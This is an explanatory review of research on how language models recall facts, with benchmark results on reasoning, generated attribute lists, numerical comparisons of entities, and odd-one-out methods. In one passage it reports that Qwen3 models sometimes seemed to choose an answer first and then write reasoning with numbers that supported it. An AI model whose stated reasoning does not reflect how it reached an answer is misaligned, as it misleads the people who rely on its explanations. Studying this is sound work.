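The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly 25–33%. The table gives results for two models with a reasoning mode, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and two that reasoned only when prompted, GPT-4.1 and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. The last column is the number of facts a model recalled only with reasoning, divided by the number of stored facts it couldn't recall without it.

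| Model | Stored (%) | Known directly (%) | Known only with reasoning (%) | Share of missed stored facts recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 21 |

In all the models with a reasoning mode, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered at most a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored. This supports the idea that reasoning mostly helps models recall facts they have stored, though a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

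These figures count only the gains from reasoning, but Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that some facts became unknown when reasoning was on. These losses may matter most for Gemma 3. Prompted reasoning made its three larger versions more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but less likely to give consistently correct answers. The models with a reasoning mode improved on both measures. Meincke and colleagues found a pattern similar to Gemma 3's on science questions.

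Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. The team compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many of the rare facts (94.5%) as the popular ones (99.5%), but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

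The direction of the question also affected recall. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning added about 12 percentage points in the first case and 19 in the second, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference in any of 104 tests.

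The headline failure rate is too high for most comparisons because the test requires answers in both directions. Texts usually name a river before giving its length, and a model comparing rivers also needs to recall the length from the name. If GPT-5's result for questions in the original order held for river lengths, it would miss about 17% of the lengths it had stored, rather than a third, and about 5% with reasoning.

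### Asking for steps and training for them

A model with a reasoning mode may still not reason about facts as well as it could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested the effect of adding "think step-by-step" to prompts for four such models. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set drawn from Google searches.

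The phrase raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.8 percentage points. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B improved from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 32.0% on Natural Questions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 0.1 and 0.2 points on the same two benchmarks. On competition mathematics, the phrase lowered accuracy for three of the four models. This suggests that their training had already taught them to reason well about mathematics but not about facts.

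Removing reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers forced three of the models to leave their reasoning empty, accuracy on the factual questions fell by 6.9 points on average. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA. Part of the drop may have occurred because an empty reasoning section is an unusual input for a model trained to reason.

Training also helped far more than the prompt did. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA by rewarding correct answers, which raised its score from 60.1% to 70.0%. Gains on other question sets were smaller. The model's reasoning didn't become noticeably more thorough. In many cases where training corrected a wrong answer, the model produced the right answer earlier in its reasoning. Reasoning may therefore help a model recall facts even when it doesn't look like a good explanation.

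### How complete and accurate are generated lists?

An attribute list requires a model to give several facts at once. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, and found that getting every item right is harder than getting one right. Some questions ask only for names, such as the films that won a particular award over six years. Others also ask for details about each item, such as who received each award nomination and whether they won.

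A list can include wrong items or omit right ones. Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall, as a score, is the share of the expected items that the model gives. In one example, a South African film award had four winners over the period. The model named three of them and added *Wonderlus*, which was only nominated, so its precision and recall were both 75%. The main score, F1, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

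With reasoning off, the best model, GPT-5.4, had an average F1 of 36.5%. Human graders checked its answers to about 200 of the questions, half of which asked for details about each item. On average, 35% of the items it listed were correct, and it listed 37% of the expected items. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 38% on both measures. Automatic scoring agreed closely with the graders, so scoring errors are not the main reason for the low numbers.

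Every model tested both with and without reasoning scored higher with it. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6% to 37.9%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 27.0% to 36.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons, had the best overall score, at 60.7%. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than these and may do considerably better.

Giving the models the source Wikipedia page helped much more. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 84.7% with the page, and the open model Gemma 4 31B rose from 16.0% to 80.5%. The models could therefore organise a good list when given the information, and their main difficulty was recalling the facts.

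Asking for details made lists much less accurate. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% on plain lists and 24.9% on lists with details. Length had a much smaller effect, with models typically scoring 1 to 3 points lower on lists of four or more items than on lists of three. This suggests that the accuracy of an attribute list depends more on the difficulty of each entry than on the number of entries.

Still, ListQA is much harder than the whale question. Its questions focus on recent events, and the model must find every item that meets several conditions. A comparative question supplies the items, and many of their attributes are common knowledge. The low scores show that lists can contain many errors, but they don't give an expected error rate for attribute lists.

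Models also differ in what they do when they can't recall an entry. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test both factual recall and whether models recognise gaps in their knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis reported in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement for its test, that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. In the firm's later results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer whenever it is unsure, so a low rate doesn't mean that it knows more. In the same results, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

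A template with a space for every attribute may encourage a model to guess, and a wrong entry may then affect the comparison. Letting the model enter "unknown" seems a sensible precaution, particularly for models that guess often, though none of these studies tested it in an attribute list.

### Why multiple-choice scores can stay flat

These gains seem to conflict with Sprague and colleagues' finding that a chain of thought added less than 2 points on MMLU questions without an equals sign. One explanation is that multiple-choice questions make recall unnecessary. For example, a model that can't name the venue of Oasis's first gig may still recognise the Boardwalk in a list of four options.

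Calderon and colleagues found some evidence for this. They tested models on the same facts with multiple-choice questions, each with three plausible wrong answers. Reversed questions had been harder than direct ones to answer from memory, but in this format they were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. So the models could often recognise a connection that they couldn't produce.

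That result concerns answers without reasoning. It shows that answer options remove one recall problem. The claim that they also remove the benefit of reasoning is an inference. Testing it would require measuring how much reasoning helps on the same facts, with and without options.

Random guessing can explain only a small part of the flat scores. Suppose reasoning raises recall from 60% to 70%, and a model guesses among four options whenever it can't recall the answer. Its multiple-choice score then rises from 70% to 77.5%, a gain of 7.5 points instead of 10. The gain would fall below 2 points only if the model could recognise, among the options, most of the answers that reasoning would otherwise have helped it recall, or if the studies differed in some other way.

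Sprague's team prompted models to reason, while the largest recall gains came from models trained to reason. Also, MMLU tests textbook knowledge, which is probably easier to recall directly than the obscure facts in SimpleQA-Verified. Recognition very likely contributes to the flat scores, but because of these differences, the studies can't show how much.

### From single facts to attribute lists

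None of these studies tested attribute lists in comparative questions, so applying their results to such lists requires inference. Like multiple choice, a comparative question names the possible answers. But "Which is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" doesn't give either river's length, so the model must still recall both. Reasoning could therefore help more on comparative questions than on MMLU, provided that the model uses the values it recalls.

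Comparisons would usually improve less than recall. A model that puts the Danube at 2,500 km instead of 2,850 km will still correctly rank it as longer than the 1,230 km Rhine. Precise recall matters mainly when the items being compared have similar values.

Attribute lists should help recall most when the subjects are unfamiliar, such as obscure rivers or little-known stadiums. They are unlikely to supply missing facts for the whale question. False entries are also most likely for unfamiliar subjects, so listing attributes could correct some answers and make others wrong.

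The priming results also complicate the choice between free and fixed lists. With a fixed list of only the two rivers' lengths, the model has to write the first length without any related facts before it. In a free list, it might first mention where the river rises and which countries it crosses, which could make the length easier to recall. If so, a fixed template should probably start with facts the model knows well, followed by the number it needs. This may matter little for a model with a reasoning mode, which can recall related facts before it starts the visible list.

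## Which is longer, taller or larger: comparing entities on a number

A model that can recall the lengths of two rivers may still name the shorter one as longer. Lehmann and colleagues measured how often this happens by asking ten models for numbers and for comparisons in separate prompts. Ranking each pair by a model's own numbers was consistently more accurate than asking the model to compare them directly. The practical problem is getting a model to use the numbers it can already recall.

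### Ten attributes, twelve prompts and three scores

The questions compared elements by atomic number, buildings by height, cities and countries by population, mountains by elevation, peppers by hotness, famous people by social media following, rivers by length, stadiums by capacity and universities by number of students. Most attributes had about 1,000 entities, though there were only 196 countries, 118 elements and 45 peppers. For each attribute, the team sorted the entities by value, split the list in half and paired every entity with one random entity from each half, so the pairs ranged from near-ties to very easy comparisons.

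The team put each pair into six templates, three for the larger item and three for the smaller, with the items in both orders, which made 12 comparison prompts per pair. They used three more prompts to get each entity's value on its own, and kept the number to which the model had assigned the highest probability. They tested open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the main test, the models had no reasoning mode or had it switched off, and the team instructed them to answer as briefly as possible.

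Suppose that an invented river, the Arlen, is 900 km long and another, the Bress, is 400 km long. A model gives both lengths correctly when asked for them separately, but names the Bress when asked which is longer. The pair then counts towards numerical accuracy, but not towards accuracy or internal consistency. There are four possible outcomes:

| Longer river by the model's numbers | River it names as longer | Accuracy | Internal consistency | Numerical accuracy |
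|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arlen | Arlen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arlen | Bress | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bress | Bress | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bress | Arlen | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Over many pairs, each score is the average of its column, so numerical accuracy exceeds accuracy by the share of pairs in the second row minus the share in the fourth. The models more often gave a wrong answer when their numbers ranked the pair correctly than a right answer when their numbers ranked it incorrectly. The smallest models did barely better than chance on direct comparisons, even though their numbers ranked many more pairs correctly.

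### Why the numbers did better

To answer directly, a model has to find both values and compare them before it writes its first word. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this under much tighter control in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented biographies for 100,000 people and trained a small language model until it could state almost everyone's birth month and university subject. They also gave each of 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score, then trained the model to compare 50,000 of the people and tested it on the others.

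When the model answered immediately which of two people had the luckier subject, it was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 50.5% for guessing. When it wrote out the two subjects first, it was right 99.6% of the time. For birth months, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 99.0%. Padding the answer with dots made no noticeable difference, so the improvement didn't come from the extra length. Training the model to write out the subjects also didn't help when it later had to answer directly.

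Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar gap in GPT-4, using about 5,000 Wikipedia biographies. GPT-4 could give people's birth dates 99% of the time, but when it compared the dates directly, it was right for only 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950 and 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest the amount of relevant training data explains the drop, but dates within one decade are also closer together, which may make them harder to compare.

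Some details of Lehmann and colleagues' method probably exaggerate the gap they report. They kept the most confident of three replies to each numerical question, which helped the numerical score, but made no such selection for comparisons. If a reply contained several numbers, their software kept the one closest to the truth, because models sometimes mentioned a year as well as a population. For cities, the prompts asking for a number specified the metropolitan area, while those asking for a comparison mentioned only "population", so a model could give inconsistent answers without making a mistake.

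Missing answers complicate comparisons between models. Llama3-8B failed to give a usable number or choice in 11.4% of cases on average, and in 47.6% for its worst attribute. The team dropped those cases from every score. If they mostly involved obscure entities, the model's numerical accuracy is too high, but its direct comparisons benefited from the same omissions.

### Order, popularity and word association

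Lehmann and colleagues examined three shortcuts a model might use instead of its numbers: which entity comes first in the question, which is more popular (measured by page views), and which has a name more closely associated with words for large values. They used word embeddings to measure this association. Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. The Mystic River's name is closer to words such as "longest" than the Bega River's is, although the Mystic is 113 km long and the Bega is 256 km.

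These shortcuts often give the right answer. The more popular of two countries was the more populous in 68% of pairs, so a model that always chose the more popular country would seem to know a fair amount about populations. The more popular of two stadiums was the larger in 65% of pairs. But the more popular of two elements had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the best known.

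To separate the shortcuts from knowledge, the team gave each question four yes-or-no labels:

- Order: does the larger entity come first?
- Popularity: is the larger entity the more popular one?
- Association: is the larger entity's name closer to the words for large values?
- Own numbers: do the model's numbers rank the pair correctly?

The labels have 16 possible combinations. For each template, the team counted the questions with the rarest combination and sampled that many from each of the others. In this balanced subset, every label is "yes" for half the questions, whatever the other labels are. For instance, a popular river is no more likely than an obscure one to come first.

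This balancing discarded a lot of data. For OLMo2-32B, it left 4,032 of 18,643 river questions but only 96 of 4,704 country questions, an average of one for each combination and template. The results pooled over all ten attributes are therefore much more reliable than those for a single attribute with few questions left.

The team measured each label's effect with a risk ratio, which divides the chance of a correct answer when the label is "yes" by the chance when it is "no":

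$$RR_F=\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid F=1)}{P(\text{correct}\mid F=0)}$$

If a model is right 75% of the time when the longer river comes first and 50% when it comes second, the ratio for order is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Some models favour the second item, so for order the team reported the ratio or its inverse, whichever was larger.

| Label | Approximate risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order | Largest of the three shortcuts in every model; almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
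| Popularity | 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Own numbers | Rose with model size, to around 1.5 in the largest models |

In most of the small and mid-sized models, order mattered more than whether the model's numbers were right. These ratios are useful for comparing labels within a model but not for comparing models, because a rise of 20 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.5 from a starting point of 40% but only 1.25 from 80%.

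Popularity also affects answers to other kinds of question. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions. The correlation between being correct and choosing a popular option was −0.89 in a condition called "Popular Trap" and +0.19 in a reversed condition. If the wrong options in the trap are the popular ones, as the name suggests, every mistake selects a popular option, so even random guessing would produce a negative correlation. How often models choose a popular option compared with chance is a better measure of the bias.

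Familiarity with an entity should help a model judge its popularity. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) asked OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters how popular various entities were. The models' pairwise comparisons matched how often the entities appeared in the training data better than their numerical scores did. Direct comparison may draw readily on familiarity, which suits questions about popularity but can mislead a model about river lengths.

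### What larger models did differently

Larger models were better at direct comparisons, but not always because their numerical estimates were more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had more accurate estimates than some much bigger models, yet did worse when comparing entities directly. To find out why, Lehmann and colleagues examined questions where a model's estimates and the shortcuts led to different answers.

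They first trained a simple statistical model to predict each choice from popularity, association and any general preference for the first or second position. The statistical model predicted the smallest language models' choices better than those models' own numbers did, but for larger models the numbers were the better predictor. They then compared the questions on which a model's choice matched its numbers with those on which it matched the shortcuts.

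In models with about 1 billion parameters, the gap between the two stated values was almost the same whether or not the model followed its numbers, differing by 0.04 standard deviations. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap was 0.79 standard deviations wider when the model followed its numbers. Larger models also relied more on shortcuts when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the prompt.

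Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose more sensibly between two strategies. But a model could produce the same pattern with only one strategy, a rough comparison biased by popularity and order. The bias would change the answer only when the two numbers were close. The team studied only what the models wrote, so the results can't distinguish these explanations.

More capable models are better at direct comparison. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on two sets of numerical attributes from Wikidata. GPT-4o got 68.0% of pairs right on the first set and 79.2% on the second, while GPT-4.1 got 81.0% and 89.4%. Both are well behind the best models of December 2026.

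### Qwen3 with reasoning switched on

To test whether reasoning would close the gap, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparisons with reasoning mode switched on in three Qwen3 models and replies limited to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points and internal consistency by nearly as much. On the balanced subset, all three shortcuts had negligible effects in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effect of order was smaller than before but still decisive.

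However, internal consistency stayed well below 100%. A model that recalled both numbers and compared them should almost always give consistent answers, so the team read a sample of the reasoning. In many cases the model seemed to choose an answer first and then give numbers that supported it, which suggests that the reasoning may not explain the answer. Some replies used arguments such as "longer rivers can have more features like waterfalls", and some skipped the reasoning entirely.

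In other replies, the model recalled different numbers than it had given before. Three printed examples show how much the numbers could change. Each row lists the values in the same order as the names.

| Question | Values when asked separately | Values in the reasoning | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mountain: Mount Davis or Grand Colombier | 2,160 m; 1,686 m | 1,482 m; 1,547 m | 979 m; 1,534 m |
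| Milder pepper: Dragon's Breath or Trinidad Scorpion Butch T | 1.0 million; 1.4 million | 2.5 million; 1.4 million | 2.48 million; 1.46 million |
| Shorter river: Breg or Krka | 120 km; 76 km | 30 km; 70 km | 49 km; 73 km |

The first and third examples come from Qwen3-32B and the second from Qwen3-8B. In all three, the separate values rank the pair wrongly but the model reached the right answer by reasoning, so each counts as inconsistent even though the answer improved. Three examples can't show how common this is, and the team found that the new numbers were often wrong too. But the examples do show that 100% internal consistency isn't the right target when reasoning can change the numbers.

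Some replies also reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer. This can't explain much of the remaining inconsistency, because only 1.1% to 1.6% of comparisons lacked a usable answer for any reason, and the team excluded them. The limit could matter more for models that write longer reasoning.

### Letting a program make the comparison

Switching on reasoning allows a model to recall both values, but nothing makes it do so or follow them. An enforced procedure does:

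1. Ask for the first entity's value in a fixed unit, in a prompt that doesn't mention the second entity.
2. Ask for the second entity's value in the same way.
3. Have a program check that each reply contains one usable number.
4. Have the program compare the numbers.

When the model gives each entity's number in response to a separate prompt and the comparison is made outside the model, the order of the entities can't affect the result. Popularity and association can affect it only by distorting the numbers. These limits don't apply to an attribute list in a single reply, because the second number may depend on the first and the model still makes the comparison.

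In *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a procedure like this by having Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rank 200 basketball players by height. In one method, the model gave each player's height and a program sorted the numbers. In others, the model compared players and a sorting algorithm turned its answers into a ranking. Asking for heights worked best for all three models. Adding written reasoning to the comparisons didn't close the gap, though the team had set reasoning effort to minimal. With web search, sorting by the heights the model gave produced a nearly perfect ranking.

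Some of the advantage may come from the sorting. Quicksort, one of the algorithms tested, picks one player and divides the others into a taller group and a shorter group. A wrong answer puts a player in the wrong group, and later comparisons within each group can't fix it. A few wrong comparisons can therefore hurt a ranking more than they would hurt the score on a test of separate pairs.

For well-known facts, ranking by a model's numbers and ranking by its pairwise comparisons may now be almost equally good. When GPT-5 mini ranked countries by population, sorting them by the numbers it gave reached a Kendall's tau of 0.996. Tau measures agreement between rankings as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A version of quicksort that checked each placement with extra comparisons reached 0.990. If there are no ties, the two methods put 99.8% and 99.5% of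 pairs in the right order.

When Zhao and colleagues asked models to rank passages by how well they answered a search query, comparing passages gave better rankings than scoring them with numbers. The model has to make up a relevance score, whereas a player's height is an existing fact, and it may be easier to judge two passages side by side than to put each on a scale.

### When the numbers are too noisy

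Errors in the numbers matter mainly when the true values are close, and a simple model shows how close. Suppose that a language model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the true values are $x$ and $y$, with $x>y$, the chance that the estimates rank them correctly is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(x/y)}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

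where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.2$, or typical errors of roughly 20%, the program would be right 99% of the time if one river were twice as long as the other. It would be right 92% of the time if the river were one and a half times as long, but only 63% of the time if it were a tenth longer. An error that affects both values equally does no harm, since overestimating every river by 30% leaves the ranking unchanged.

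When the estimates are that close, a direct comparison could in principle do better, because a model may have information about the pair that the separate estimates lack. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found evidence of this in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, which required no recall of facts. They then trained simple statistical models, called probes, to estimate each number's size from the language model's internal activity. Comparing the two estimates became less reliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance when they were within about 15% of each other.

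Another probe, trained to identify the larger number directly, was more than 90% accurate overall and generally did better on close pairs. Although the language models encoded this information, they answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time when asked to compare the numbers. GPT-4.1 did much better, at 94%. The models were always right when both numbers were in the same notation, so an attribute list should at least use the same format for each entry.

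Comparisons across different units need the same care. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examined comparisons such as 110 cm with 1.2 m. Differences between the numerals and between the unit sizes predicted the models' answers better than the exact converted quantities did. A program can convert units without error, or a template can avoid the need for conversion by asking for every length in kilometres.

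Comparing separate estimates can give the wrong answer even when the units match. The model's estimates were 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka, so a program would wrongly call the Krka shorter. Having the model reason before it gives each number might help, since reasoning improves recall, and a program could still compare the numbers. Lehmann and colleagues collected numbers only with reasoning off, so they didn't test this combination.

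### Sweetness has no kilometres

Graded attributes such as sweetness are harder to turn into numbers because they have no standard unit to ask for. Chatterjee and colleagues instead ranked the 590 foods by the probability that the largest GPT-3 model gave to the word "sweet" after text such as "apple tastes". The rankings' correlation with the trained tasters' scores was 0.55 for sweetness, 0.63 for saltiness and only 0.27 for bitterness.

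Some of the mistakes were very large. The tasters ranked chocolate with nuts 15th for sweetness, but GPT-3 ranked it 201st. The tasters ranked cooked green cabbage 512th, but GPT-3 ranked it 49th, ahead of fruit cake at 265th. A program comparing GPT-3's scores would rank cabbage as sweeter than cake. The score itself may be part of the problem. People rarely write that chocolate tastes sweet, so the probability of the word partly measures association, much like the shortcut in the river questions.

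Kumar and colleagues trained open models further on numerical attributes from Wikidata and then tested them on other attributes, including taste. For single pairs, scoring each item separately was sometimes more accurate than comparing the two and sometimes less. On sweetness, Mistral-7B was right 70.2% of the time when it scored each food separately and 59.4% when it compared them. Llama3-8B was right 63.8% of the time with separate scores and 68.2% with comparisons.

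Comparisons had a clearer advantage when the team combined many of them into a ranking. One method gave each food the score

$$w_i=\frac{\text{wins}_i-\text{losses}_i}{\text{comparisons}_i}$$

For sourness, separate scores from a version of Llama3-8B trained on a broader set of attributes had a correlation of 0.24 with the tasters' ranking. Five comparisons per food raised this to 0.47, and thirty raised it to 0.49. For sweetness, the figures were 0.59, 0.60 and 0.65. Errors in a food's comparisons with different foods can partly cancel out, while an error in its only score stays in the ranking. The comparisons also required more questions, so averaging several separate scores for each food would have been a fairer test.

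Repeated or averaged scores can work well. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) had models rate texts on qualities such as the negativity of political advertisements. The prompts included five examples, and the final score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. These scores were at least as reliable as pairwise comparison on all three datasets, though human raters tend to be more accurate when they compare two texts than when they score each one separately.

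In their later study, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert scored each food by measuring how close a model's internal representation of it was to the model's representation of a description such as "a very sweet food". After further training, Llama3-8B ranked 72.7% of taste pairs correctly with this method, slightly more than the 71.9% that the best open model achieved with pairwise questions. But for the heights of everyday things, Mistral-24B was right 65.7% of the time with separate scores and 92.2% with pairwise questions, so separate scores aren't always better, even for a physical attribute. The case for them is strongest when a model can recall an actual measurement, such as a river's length in kilometres.

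## Finding the odd one out from a list of differences

An odd-one-out question has no lengths or heights for a program to compare, but the program can instead use the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. *ThinkSum* (Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected these probabilities with many short prompts and combined them by ordinary arithmetic. It compared this method with direct answers, chains of thought and generated lists of differences. The models tested are long out of date, but the results show how hard it is to tell whether a list itself improved an answer.

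### Glass, head, arm, leg, hand, foot

The questions came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each question lists four to six words, all but one of which are related in meaning or grammar. The paper shows four methods of answering one of them, "Pick the odd word out: glass, head, arm, leg, hand, foot".

For a direct answer, the model gets the question and chooses a word.

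A chain-of-thought prompt starts with worked examples, in which the reasoning is a single sentence that names the shared category. For the words blue, pink, magenta and banana, the reasoning is "All words are colors except banana." Given a list of body parts that also includes the word glass, a model that follows this pattern would write that all the words are body parts except glass.

For the third method, the team had a model list differences between items, cleaned up the list and placed it above the question in the prompt. For the glass puzzle, the list has eleven sentences, including "Glass is transparent", "Head is on top of the body" and "Hand has 5 fingers". The clean-up kept only sentences that mention exactly one of the puzzle's words, so it would delete a direct contrast such as "a hand has fingers but a foot has toes". The remaining sentences were closer to a free attribute list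 than to a list of differences.

In ThinkSum, the model never sees the question. A program gives it the text "List of words: head," and records how probable "arm" is as the next entry. It does the same for every ordered pair, of which six words have 30. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of word $i$ after word $j$, the program picks

$$\arg\min_i\prod_{j\neq i}P_{ij}$$

which is the word that the model least expects to see after the others. This method uses no attributes at all.

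The team also tested phrase relatedness, a similarity-ranking task. One question asks whether "home town" is most related to "town center", "location", "native city" or "home run". These are the accuracies on both tasks for the original GPT-3 and for text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained further:

| Method | Odd one out, GPT-3 | Odd one out, text-davinci-002 | Phrases, GPT-3 | Phrases, text-davinci-002 |
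|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.27 | not given | 0.59 | not given |
| Chain of thought | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Differences in the prompt | not given | 0.71 | not given | 0.75 |
| ThinkSum | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Guessing would score between 0.17 and 0.25 on odd-one-out questions, depending on the number of words, so GPT-3's direct answers were barely better than chance. With ThinkSum, the same model scored 0.80, which equals the average human score, and GPT-2 XL, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters, scored 0.71. GPT-3 had the information it needed but didn't use it when answering directly, like the models that had two rivers' lengths right but named the shorter one.

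With chain of thought, GPT-3 scored 0.55 on phrase relatedness, 4 points below its best direct score of 0.59, which it reached with three worked examples. Its direct score was 0.42 with one example and 0.37 with none. The paper prints one worked example for chain of thought on this task. If that was the whole prompt, the fairer comparison is with 0.42, and chain of thought helped by 13 points.

With text-davinci-002, the list of differences scored 7 points higher than chain of thought on odd-one-out questions but 4 points lower on phrases. The table has no direct-answer scores for that model, so it doesn't show how much either format improved the answers.

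### What the gap between 0.84 and 0.71 measures

The 13-point gap between ThinkSum and the list of differences doesn't measure the benefit of handling a list properly, because the ThinkSum method that scored 0.84 didn't use a list. It replaced attributes with word association, replaced the model's own choice with a calculation, and dropped the question from the prompt. Any of these changes could account for the gap.

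Ozturkler and colleagues also tried two methods that kept the facts and moved only the final choice outside the model. Both methods use each fact as a template and put every word into it. "Head is on top of the body" becomes "Glass is on top of the body", "Arm is on top of the body" and so on, and the model assigns a probability to each sentence.

With minority voting, each fact votes for the word that makes its sentence least probable, and the word with the most votes is the answer. The other method assumes that the words and facts belong to two hidden groups. For word $i$, fact $f$ and group $c$, it fits

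$$P(i,f)=\sum_{c}P(c)\,P(i\mid c)\,P(f\mid c)$$

and looks for the word that is most likely to be alone in its group. It can also pick out the facts that characterise the majority, so it offers a reason for its answer. Both methods resemble Tversky's contrast model in relying on which features the items share, though they use probabilities in place of counts.

For text-davinci-002, the odd-one-out scores were:

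| What the model supplied | How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the words | By the model, with the facts in its prompt | 0.71 |
| Facts about the words | By votes | 0.70 |
| Facts about the words | By hidden groups | 0.67 |
| Probabilities of word pairs | By multiplying them | 0.84 |

When the evidence consists of facts, moving the decision outside the model barely changes the result. The comparison isn't exact, because the list in the prompt came from six generated differences and the other two methods used five. Still, it suggests that the 0.84 came mostly from word association.

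With text-davinci-001, an earlier version, the hidden-group method scored 0.77 and word association 0.74, so attributes aren't necessarily worse evidence in general. The paper gives no margins of error, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The word-association calculation could pick a word as the odd one out just because it is rare, since a rare word has a low probability after almost any other word. On some other tasks, the team corrected for this by dividing by a baseline probability, but the odd-one-out formula has no such correction. Phrase relatedness avoids the problem because the program always scores the same phrase ("home town") and changes only the option in front of it.

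Puzzles about ordering objects show more clearly how much outside calculation can add. In one example, clues such as "The black book is to the left of the purple book" determine the order of five books on a shelf. Text-davinci-002 translated the clues into inequalities. Accuracy was 0.39 with chain of thought, 0.50 when the translation was placed in the prompt above the question, and 0.77 when a program tried the possible arrangements and combined the model's probabilities for the resulting inequalities.

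Here both methods started from the same kind of translation, so the 27-point gap comes from how they used it. Sprague and colleagues likewise found that software carried out a plan better than a model did. Five books can stand in 120 orders, which is a lot to search in one pass. Seeing that glass isn't a body part requires no search, which may be why voting on the facts didn't help.

### Why more differences can make the answer worse

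With the list in the prompt, accuracy rose as the team added differences, peaked at six and then fell. When the team instead combined the facts by a vote outside the model, accuracy kept rising as the number of facts increased. The reported 0.71 uses the best list length found in this experiment, so someone who had to choose a length in advance might do worse.

The paper doesn't explain the fall. One possible cause is recency, a model's tendency to give more weight to text near the end of its prompt. The paper illustrates this with a different task that uses invented words. A "binne" is any furry four-legged creature, a "bam" is a simple dwelling, and the task is to identify whom a "binne bam" is for. Without examples, the model gives "people" a probability of 55% and "animals" 44%. Adding five examples of binnes followed by five of bams changes this only to 51% and 48%, which is consistent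 with recency because the bams come last and dwellings suggest people.

ThinkSum instead puts each pair of examples into its own sentence, such as "A cat cottage is a place for", and averages over all 25 combinations. "Animals" then gets 65%. Since each pair has a separate prompt, no example comes last.

The list for the glass puzzle could have the same problem. Only its first sentence is about glass. The next ten are about body parts, and the one nearest the question is about the hand. A model that gives too much weight to the end might answer "hand". The paper doesn't report what the model answered with this list. It also doesn't put the bams before the binnes, which would be the obvious way to test for recency.

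Other causes are possible. Two of the eleven sentences are repeats, one about the head's position and one about the hand's five fingers. Later entries in a long list may also be less relevant or accurate than earlier ones.

Voting handles weak facts better, as long as they favour the right word on average. If each fact votes for glass 40% of the time and for each of the five body parts 12% of the time, and the program breaks ties at random, a vote among three independent facts picks glass 47% of the time. This figure approaches 100% as the number of facts grows. Repeated facts aren't independent, so listing twice that a hand has five fingers helps less than listing two independent facts.

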